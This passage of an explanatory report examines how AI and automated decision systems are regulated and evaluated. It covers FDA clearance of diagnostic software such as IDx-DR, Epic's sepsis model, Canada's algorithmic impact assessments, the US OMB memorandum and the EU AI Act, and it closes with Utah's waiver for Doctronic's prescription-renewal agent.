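### Why working alone called for a prospective study

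The FDA's summary of its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, doesn't state outright why the agency wanted a prospective study, but the special controls it set for this type of device suggest the reason. Manufacturers must measure performance under the expected conditions of use, check how much results vary with the operator and the camera, and test whether the operator training works.

These questions matter more when software works alone. A radiologist read every mammogram that ImageChecker marked, but nobody in a primary care office is likely to notice that IDx-DR has missed a case. Its accuracy also depends on the novice who takes the photographs, and a test on professionally taken photographs would not measure that effect. In a separate study, three operators using two cameras put each of 24 patients through the whole process ten times. For 23 of the patients, the software gave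 the same answer every time it could read the images.

An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower figure in clinics to a stricter reference standard, less skilled photographers and a less selective group of patients. If the company had relied on the laboratory result, it would have told doctors to expect the software to miss three cases in every 100 instead of about 13.

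The choice of reference standard can affect measured accuracy even more than the setting does. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that IDx-DR, tested on images from a Dutch diabetes programme, had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another. When a hospital compares two products by their advertised sensitivity, any difference could easily come from the grading scales rather than the products.

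The trial did not follow patients to see whether they visited a specialist or kept their sight, so the FDA inferred the benefit from the system's accuracy, as it had with mammography software. The inference was safer this time because doctors already knew that finding retinopathy early helps. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports that screening and early treatment reduce the risk of blindness by about 56%. The baseline for comparison was also low, because ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had caught between 33% and 73% of cases in earlier studies that used the same grading scale.

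The FDA's reasoning about missed cases is less convincing. It noted that the disease progresses slowly and that patients should still see their eye specialist every year, which would catch some of the software's mistakes. But the case for IDx-DR is that many patients skip those visits, and a reassuring result could make them even less likely to go.

### What the typical device comes with

IDx-DR needed De Novo classification because it had no predicate, but most AI devices have one and use the 510(k) route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public documents on all 903 AI devices the agency had listed by the end of August 2024. Of these, 97.1% had come through 510(k), 22 devices through De Novo classification and two through premarket approval. About three-quarters of the 903 devices were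 for radiology.

| What the public documents report | Devices | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised study | 12 | 1.3% |
| Prospective study without randomisation | 41 | 4.5% |
| Retrospective study | 193 | 21.4% |
| Clinical study of unstated design | 259 | 28.7% |
| Explicitly no clinical study | 218 | 24.1% |
| No information either way | 180 | 19.9% |

The first four rows add up to the 55.9% of devices with a reported clinical performance study. Hospitals could often learn little even about these 505 devices. Only 36% had a published sensitivity figure, 29% had results by sex and 23% by age.

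Researchers can randomise patients and then measure only how accurately the software reads their scans, so a randomised study does not necessarily measure patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that patients fared better, covering every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the medical literature for outcome studies and followed links from the FDA's device pages to a public register of clinical trials.

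They found registered trials for 34 devices and published results for 12. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit in 28 of the 34 trials, and a process measure, such as staff efficiency, in three. Only three trials had a main outcome that patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. The IDx-DR trial's main outcome was not of this kind.

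The true number is probably higher than three. Windecker and colleagues found prospective or randomised studies for 53 devices in a shorter list, so some studies were evidently missing from the register or not linked to the device. A search starting from the FDA's pages can also miss trials that begin after clearance. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, started more than two years after the FDA cleared Transpara, and its results on interval cancers appeared only after the search ended. But even if the search missed nine out of ten outcome trials, about 98% of devices would still have no outcome trial.

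### What a missing study proves

The audits cover only what the FDA published. A 510(k) submission can contain test reports that the manufacturer treats as confidential, and the public summary may leave them out. When a summary doesn't mention a clinical study, as with 180 of the 903 devices, the FDA may have reviewed one or may have decided that laboratory tests were enough. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing public evidence doesn't show that the agency did its job badly.

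Even when a clearance is explicitly described as having no study, it can rely on an earlier one. In June 2021, the FDA cleared a new version of IDx's retinopathy software from the company's successor, Digital Diagnostics. According to Innolitics, the company supplied software tests and a study of whether untrained staff could use the revised screens, but no new clinical data. Someone counting clearances could record this one as having no clinical evidence, although the submission relied on the 900-patient trial from 2018.

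Many devices also do less than IDx-DR. If a program only makes a scan less grainy, tests on stored scans may answer most of the questions about it. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the 1,357 devices by risk or by how independently they work, so their total doesn't show how many should have had an outcome trial.

The gaps do mean that hospitals and patients can't check the evidence themselves. For instance, a hospital that wants to know whether a product works on older women will usually have to ask the manufacturer or run its own test.

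### Recalls

If clinical studies catch serious defects, devices without such studies should be recalled more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research had reported for 510(k) devices in general.

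Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. But they did not adjust for whether a product included hardware, which can overheat, break or deliver the wrong dose regardless of how good the product's AI is.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did take hardware into account, using the 903 devices from the earlier audit. In the raw figures, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices explicitly stated to have had no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of products combining software with hardware and only 2.1% of software-only products.

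Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, the link with clinical evidence became much weaker. Devices with no information about a study had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. For one typical combination of software and hardware, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Those estimates were also very uncertain because the analysis included only 43 recalled devices.

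Recalls are a poor measure of whether medical AI works. A manufacturer can recall an accurate product over a faulty cable, and may never recall a program that misses one cancer in three if nobody compares its results with patients' outcomes. Mammography CAD, for example, had very few recalls.

### Changing a device after clearance

Developers often want to retrain a model after clearance, but a significant change normally requires a new submission. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain changes in advance. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

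A plan has three parts, according to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*. The first describes the modifications the manufacturer may make. The second is a protocol for developing and testing them, with pass marks set beforehand. The third assesses their benefits and risks.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without an invasive procedure. The FDA accepted the plan when it first authorised the product. To release the update without a new submission, the developers had to:

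- retrain the model and test it on data from different patients
- meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original version
- show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for any of the patient subgroups they tested.

The second condition requires Fibresolve's overall accuracy to meet a fixed standard, which prevents small losses in performance from adding up as they could under Nasdaq's arrangement for its trading model.

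Subgroups are less protected, because each update is compared with the previous version. Suppose a plan allowed sensitivity in a subgroup to fall by up to three percentage points at each update. After four updates, sensitivity for that group could fall from 85% to 73% without any update failing the comparison, and improvements for other patients could hide the decline in the overall figure. A fixed minimum for each subgroup would prevent this.

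Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 17%. Most of those devices were authorised before the final guidance, so the share may have risen. A manufacturer also has to know in advance what it will want to change, which is difficult when a better kind of model may appear within months.

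### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals can also get AI from the company that supplies their patient records system, sometimes without FDA clearance. In 2018, Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. The software calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score was high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

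The best-known outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis and generated alerts for 18% of all patients. By these figures, only about one in eight patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

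Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs and looked at when they first appeared. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not meaningful to patients, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis at some point, but an alert helps only if it comes before doctors notice the sepsis themselves.

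In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system could adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 patient visits to four health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

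False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each hospital, 13% to 26% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, its alerts would have missed many more cases.

On Epic's advice, the researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. With those cases included, the threshold there caught only about 42% of the total. Excluding them was practical because early scores were unreliable, but a hospital needs to know about the exclusion before deciding how much to trust the absence of an alert.

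For the cases it caught, the new version typically gave a warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors ordered tests or antibiotics that suggested they suspected sepsis. The study did not test whether the alerts led to faster treatment or fewer deaths.

### Decision support that needs no review

Congress drew the boundary of the FDA's authority in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The agency explains how it interprets the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

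- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a continuous heart trace.
- It works with medical information such as test results, patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

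IDx-DR fails the first condition because it analyses images. An AI system that prescribed drugs by itself would fail the third.

The FDA has relaxed its policy on some clinical decision support software. In September 2022, it took a strict view, and *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2022) quoted a headline saying that the agency wanted to regulate AI tools that warn of sepsis as devices. Software that gave a single recommendation used to fall outside the exemption from device rules. In new guidance, first issued on 6 January 2026 and revised later that month, the FDA says it will not enforce those rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

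A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go on sale without FDA review. If the same program predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, the FDA still considers it a device subject to oversight. The agency argues that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its result. Sepsis alerts call for such urgent decisions, and CITI Program, which trains researchers, lists them and stroke alerts among the functions that the FDA still regulates.

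Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that will let more products reach the market without review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA's approach to urgent decisions is essentially unchanged, and that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as urgent. According to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued the guidance.

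When software is exempt from FDA clearance, the hospital decides whether to approve it. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data and validation results in plain language, so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their patients. But the agency doesn't check the description before launch, and a doctor who can see why a program made a recommendation still can't tell how often its recommendations are wrong.

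### Would more evidence help patients or delay useful tools?

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the 2026 changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The argument for speed is serious, because patients can also suffer when a good product arrives late. Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients with diabetes, 200 of them have retinopathy that needs a specialist, and half of those 200 will not have an eye examination this year. If the practice tested everyone with software as sensitive as IDx-DR, it would find about 87 of the 100 people who would otherwise go undiagnosed, so each year of delay would leave those 87 at risk.

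Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want much more evidence, concede that the version under test may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. They also note that investors reward young companies for getting clearance and that insurers often pay for cleared products whether or not they help. A company that voluntarily runs a long trial may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

That is an argument for a common rule, since requiring every competitor to test would remove the competitive disadvantage of testing. Speed also has drawbacks, as when insurers and Medicare paid for mammography CAD for years before researchers established that it did not improve accuracy.

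How long a study takes depends on what it measures. IDx enrolled all 900 patients in about seven months, and the FDA authorised the product three months after receiving the application. The Swedish trial took nearly five years from its first patients to its results on interval cancers. A delay that long would be hard to justify for every program that measures a tumour, but a prospective accuracy study is a much smaller burden and easier to justify, particularly for software that works without a clinician's review.

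Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that manufacturers test a device on varied past cases before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then run an outcome trial of at least 2,000. A trial of 2,000 would be too small for some uses. At the rates in the Swedish trial, 2,000 women would have only about three interval cancers, far too few to compare two methods of screening.

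Lee and colleagues suggest another compromise, a temporary clearance that lapses unless the manufacturer produces confirmatory data. Patients would get early access, and the manufacturer would have a deadline. But hospitals may have built their routines around the product by the time the clearance expires, which would put pressure on the FDA to extend it even if the data were late or disappointing.

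An outcome trial before launch is most justified when nobody knows whether acting on an accurate result helps. Doctors already had good evidence that treating retinopathy early prevents blindness, so an accuracy study could support a decision. But a correct sepsis alert may come too late, add nothing to what doctors already know or be missed among false alarms. A hospital group could test whether the alerts help by introducing them ward by ward in random order and comparing deaths and time to treatment, which would delay the last wards by only a few months.

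## Government-wide rules from 2019: impact assessments and mandatory testing

In April 2019, Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, introduced one set of rules for automated decisions across most of the federal government. The United States and the European Union later wrote rules of similar breadth. All three prescribed a process for assessing risk and let whoever builds or uses the system set most of the standards, because a benefits model and a sepsis alert fail in different ways, and a rule that covers both can't easily specify a test for each.

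### How Canada's questionnaire produces a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in a decision about someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It does not cover systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the directive may cover AI agents that delegate tasks or make transactions, in which case departments will need a way to apply its conditions to them.

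Before launch, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department will manage it, worth up to 77. If the department gets at least 80% of the points for managing risk, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. The directive's 2023 text attaches these requirements to each level:

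| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Can software make the final decision? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Explanation | General description published | Given with each refusal | Given with each refusal | Given with each refusal |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
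| Special approval before launch | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, the department must also notify the public that it uses the system and have at least one qualified expert review it, or at least two at Level IV. Instead of getting an expert review, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, departments choose their own reviewers.

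The deduction can move a project to a lower level. A project with 95 risk points has 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If it also earns at least 62 points for managing risk, its score falls to about 81, or 48%. That puts it at Level II, where software can make the final decision.

The weighting is also odd, because questions about data carry up to 55 points, more than the 52 for questions about the system's impact on people. In principle, a system with the worst possible answers about its impact and the type of decision, but no points elsewhere, would score 60 and reach only Level II. Under the instructions, staff who don't know an answer are to select the option with the lowest score, so a team that has not investigated a risk gets the same score as one that has ruled it out.

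Some duties apply at every level. Departments must set up processes to test the data and the model for unintended bias and other unfair effects, check that the data are accurate, monitor outcomes, and consult lawyers from the start. They must also publish information on how effective the system is once it is in use.

### A published assessment, worked through

Canada's employment department used the questionnaire for a model that sorts Employment Insurance claims. When a claim gets new information, such as a corrected record from an employer, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks arise each year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would increase the benefit, decrease it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases so that officers can concentrate on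 the rest.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the points for each answer:

| Area | Points | Answers that earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | Without the system, service would be slow or inefficient (2) |
| Algorithm | 0 | Neither secret nor difficult to explain |
| Decision | 1 | It concerns social assistance (1) |
| Impact | 9 | Partial automation (2), reversible effects (1), brief effects (1), "little to no impact" in five areas (5) |
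| Data | 18 | Personal information (4), used in decisions about the same people (2), several sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), security level and who controls and collects the data (4) |
| Total | 30 | |

The version of the tool with 51 risk questions had a maximum of 126 points, according to an earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The model's 30 points are 24% of that, which puts it at Level I. The department's 29 points for managing risk were too few for a deduction, but the model was Level I without one. At that level, the department did not have to get an expert review, notify claimants or train staff.

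The result was close to Level II. In an earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* from Employment and Social Development Canada, the same analyst had assessed a one-off model that did the same job on a backlog of old claims. Asked whether that project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, the analyst answered "yes", which added three points. The answer for the newer model was "no". If "yes" was still worth three points, it would have raised the newer model's score to 33 points, or 26%, which is Level II. The scrutiny may have faded, but the department's own answer to this question determined whether an expert reviewed the model.

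Accuracy does not count toward the questionnaire's score. The only performance figure in the newer assessment is in a text box, where the department wrote that the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". The earlier assessment gave a similar figure and added that only about 10% of recalculations change the benefit.

The 90% could mean that nine in ten of the claims the model marks "no change" really need none. The model would then be no better at finding these claims than picking at random, because about nine in ten of all claims need no change. The 90% could also mean that the model correctly marks nine in ten of the claims that need no change. That would be more useful, but it would not show how many underpaid claimants have their files closed. For the older backlog, the department estimated that claimants whose increases the model missed would lose a median of C$300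 and an average of C$900.

As a safeguard, the department planned to have officers manually check a random sample of the claims marked "no change", which could reveal how often the model was wrong. Officers would also recalculate a claim if the claimant asked about it, although at Level I nobody had to tell claimants that software had assessed their files.

### What the official reviews found missing

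In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found several gaps in the original directive. It did not protect federal employees from automated decisions about them, such as hiring decisions. It required tests for bias in the data but not in the model. Departments had to get expert reviews but did not have to publish anything about them or finish them before launch. The directive also did not require departments to justify automating a decision.

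Compliance was hard to judge. Departments had published only five assessments since the directive took effect. The reviewers suggested that the number was low because the pandemic had diverted staff, few systems were new enough to qualify, and some departments may not have known about the directive. The Treasury Board Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the rules.

Amendments in April 2023 closed most of these gaps. The directive now covers internal services, and departments must publish the assessment and the expert review's findings before launch.

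The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official sign a summary of how each system meets the rules and send it to the Secretariat before launch. Five years after the directive began, the review also proposed requiring departments to test for accuracy, but set no minimum level. Departments would have to record complaints and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. The government amended the directive in June 2025 after this review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

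Outsiders still had trouble finding out which systems existed. In 2025 a Treasury Board official said that the government had no "full and complete list" of its uses of AI (Canadian Press, via Global News). That November the government published a register of more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, ranging from early research to tools in daily use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries described technical capabilities but often left out how staff used their discretion, what training they had, and how uncertain the results were. The researchers warned that such a register could become a "performative compliance exercise".

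Many of the 409 systems in the register do not make or support decisions about people's rights, so the number of entries can't be compared directly with the number of published assessments. But the legal scholar Teresa Scassa noted in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some of the required assessments were on the government's portal, and she suggested linking each entry to its assessment.

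### The US memorandum of April 2025

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration but kept many of its safeguards.

The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, safety or access to services. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system. The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, pretrial detention, immigration risk assessments and benefit fraud detection. An agency can decide that a particular use in these categories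 is not high-impact if an official explains why in writing.

The definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It would therefore have exempted Robodebt's averaging formula, which Canada's directive would have covered.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
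- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate the system
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- give users and the public a way to comment.

The impact assessment requires more relevant evidence than Canada's questionnaire. An agency must compare the expected benefits with its existing process, show that the data suit the purpose, and have the assessment reviewed by an employee who did not help develop the system. A named official then signs to accept the risk. But the agency can support its claims about benefits with "qualitative analysis" instead of measurements, and the agency itself decides what result is good enough.

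Agencies can avoid the practices in two main ways. One is a waiver, which an agency's chief AI officer can grant from any of the practices for a specific system after finding that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still justified, and the agency must publish a summary.

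Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. Agencies must still follow the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense because agencies often get their evidence from pilots. But the memorandum sets no maximum size or length and does not require the agency to decide beforehand what result would end the project. By contrast, a state that expands a food assistance system without federal approval of its pilot results can lose funding.

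### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using high-impact AI that did not comply. The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and several did not reply.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had by far the most high-impact uses of any agency for which FedScoop gave a number. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed systems, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, and listed one remaining high-impact use, a program that removes personal information from documents.

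Other agencies' claims were harder to reconcile with their records. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review and monitoring plan were unfinished. The State Department had retired one use, and its inventory gave no information on an appeal process for the other two. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

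The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified an AI records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These decisions may have been correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But each agency made the decision about its own systems, and reclassification removed the need to test them.

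The Department of Energy was also one of the few agencies using a waiver. It had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it did not classify the tool as high-impact.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not published updated inventories and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph people and check their faces against a database. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the partial government shutdown, which had affected the department for more than 50 days, did not excuse missing a deadline it had known about for a year.

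### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to private companies as well as public bodies. It classifies a system as high-risk if the system is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that already need an outside safety assessment. It also lists high-risk uses, including decisions about welfare benefits, hiring, education, policing, migration and justice. A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

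The form of assessment depends on the category:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before launch |
|---|---|
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | The outside body that assesses the product under existing law |
| Biometric system on the list | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself |
| Any other listed use | The provider |

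A "provider" is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name, so a city that builds its own welfare model can be a provider. In a self-assessment, the provider checks its quality management and technical documentation, and whether the system meets the law's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Many public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it.

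The law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Providers must test their systems against measures and thresholds they defined in advance, and state each system's accuracy in its instructions. This testing requirement is closer to a prospective study's fixed plan than anything in the Canadian questionnaire, but for most listed uses the provider both sets the threshold and decides whether the system has met it.

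Harmonised standards are supposed to make these duties more specific, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Until the relevant standards exist, providers of listed biometric systems can't choose self-assessment.

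Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

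### Australia after the Royal Commission

Australia's reforms have mostly concerned advice, oversight and disclosure. The government changed how departments prepare budget proposals and re-established the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors the system for reviewing official decisions. From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make or substantially shape significant decisions. The requirement covers simple formulas as well as AI.

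Under this rule, people could have learned that a program was helping to calculate their debts, but not how many of the debts were wrong, because the amendment does not require agencies to measure accuracy. A separate federal AI policy requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements about how they use AI.

### Evidence or paperwork?

None of these rules sets a minimum level of performance. A Canadian department could complete its assessment correctly for a model that was wrong half the time. The US memorandum requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what that level is.

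The US rule is the most likely to have stopped systems, since the Labor Department, NASA and Veterans Affairs all reported pausing, removing or withdrawing some. FedScoop does not report that any of these systems had failed an accuracy test, so the agencies may have acted because required steps were missing. The EU's rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so they can't have stopped any.

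Paperwork can still be useful if it is public. The employment department's assessment did not establish that its model worked, but it contained enough information for a journalist or a claimant's lawyer to see which figure was missing and ask how many underpaid people had their claims closed. Such a question would have been much harder to ask about Robodebt in 2015, when even the budget proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

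There are also good reasons not to set the same minimum performance for every system. A model that misses 10% of cases might be acceptable for sorting routine files but not for deciding who loses a benefit. A fixed minimum could also block software that is mediocre but much better than the process it would replace. Heavy requirements for every use would take staff away from the riskiest uses and give agencies more reason to classify a system as low-risk.

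Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU's postponement delayed this problem without solving it. The missing standards support part of the complaint, because providers can't plan efficiently for requirements whose details nobody has written.

These objections apply to a universal threshold, but not to requiring each agency to set its own threshold before testing and publish the result beside the baseline. For the Employment Insurance model, the department could have set a maximum share of underpaid claimants whose files it would accept closing by mistake, then checked a random sample of closed files against that limit. An agency could still lower its standard after a bad result, as US border officials did when they dropped their target for photographing travellers, but it would have to do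 so publicly.

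## AI agents from 2025: Utah's prescription renewals and other first approvals

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let an AI agent from the health technology company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The agent interviews a patient, checks pharmacy records, decides whether a drug is still suitable and sends the order to a pharmacy. A doctor approves every order for the first 250 patients, after which the plan is for the agent to send most orders without prior approval. This approval is a contract for one product, unlike the government-wide rules in Canada and the United States, so officials could have specified how accurate the agent had to be. The contract contains no such figure.

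### What the state waived

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made the contract under SB 149, the 2024 law that authorizes its temporary waivers. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the office had already made agreements with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose certain dental conditions.

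Doctronic needed a waiver because only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs. The waiver's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties had signed by 24 October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice when the AI renews a prescription, and not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who never dealt with the patient.

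Patients keep the right to sue. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

But Utah cannot waive federal law, and the FDA's exemption for decision support would not cover an agent that prescribes by itself. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell a reporter whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

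### How the agent handles a request

A patient confirms their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose from the picture, matches the name to the patient, and searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for more recent records. If it finds a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a doctor.

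The agent then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that were due. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists are told that the order came from an AI. A language model checks every conversation for problems.

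The list attached to the agreement has 192 drugs in nine classes, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances and injections.

### The evidence before launch

When Utah announced the pilot in January 2026, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The figure comes from a study that the company submitted with its proposal and that both of its founders co-wrote. Across 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but its leading diagnosis matched only 81% of the time.

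The study did not test prescription renewals. An urgent-care patient usually has a new complaint, and the clinician must decide that day what to do about it. A clinician renewing a prescription must decide whether a drug that suited the patient last year still does, which may depend on a change in blood pressure or kidney function that the patient hasn't noticed. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent would renew a drug that a patient should stop taking.

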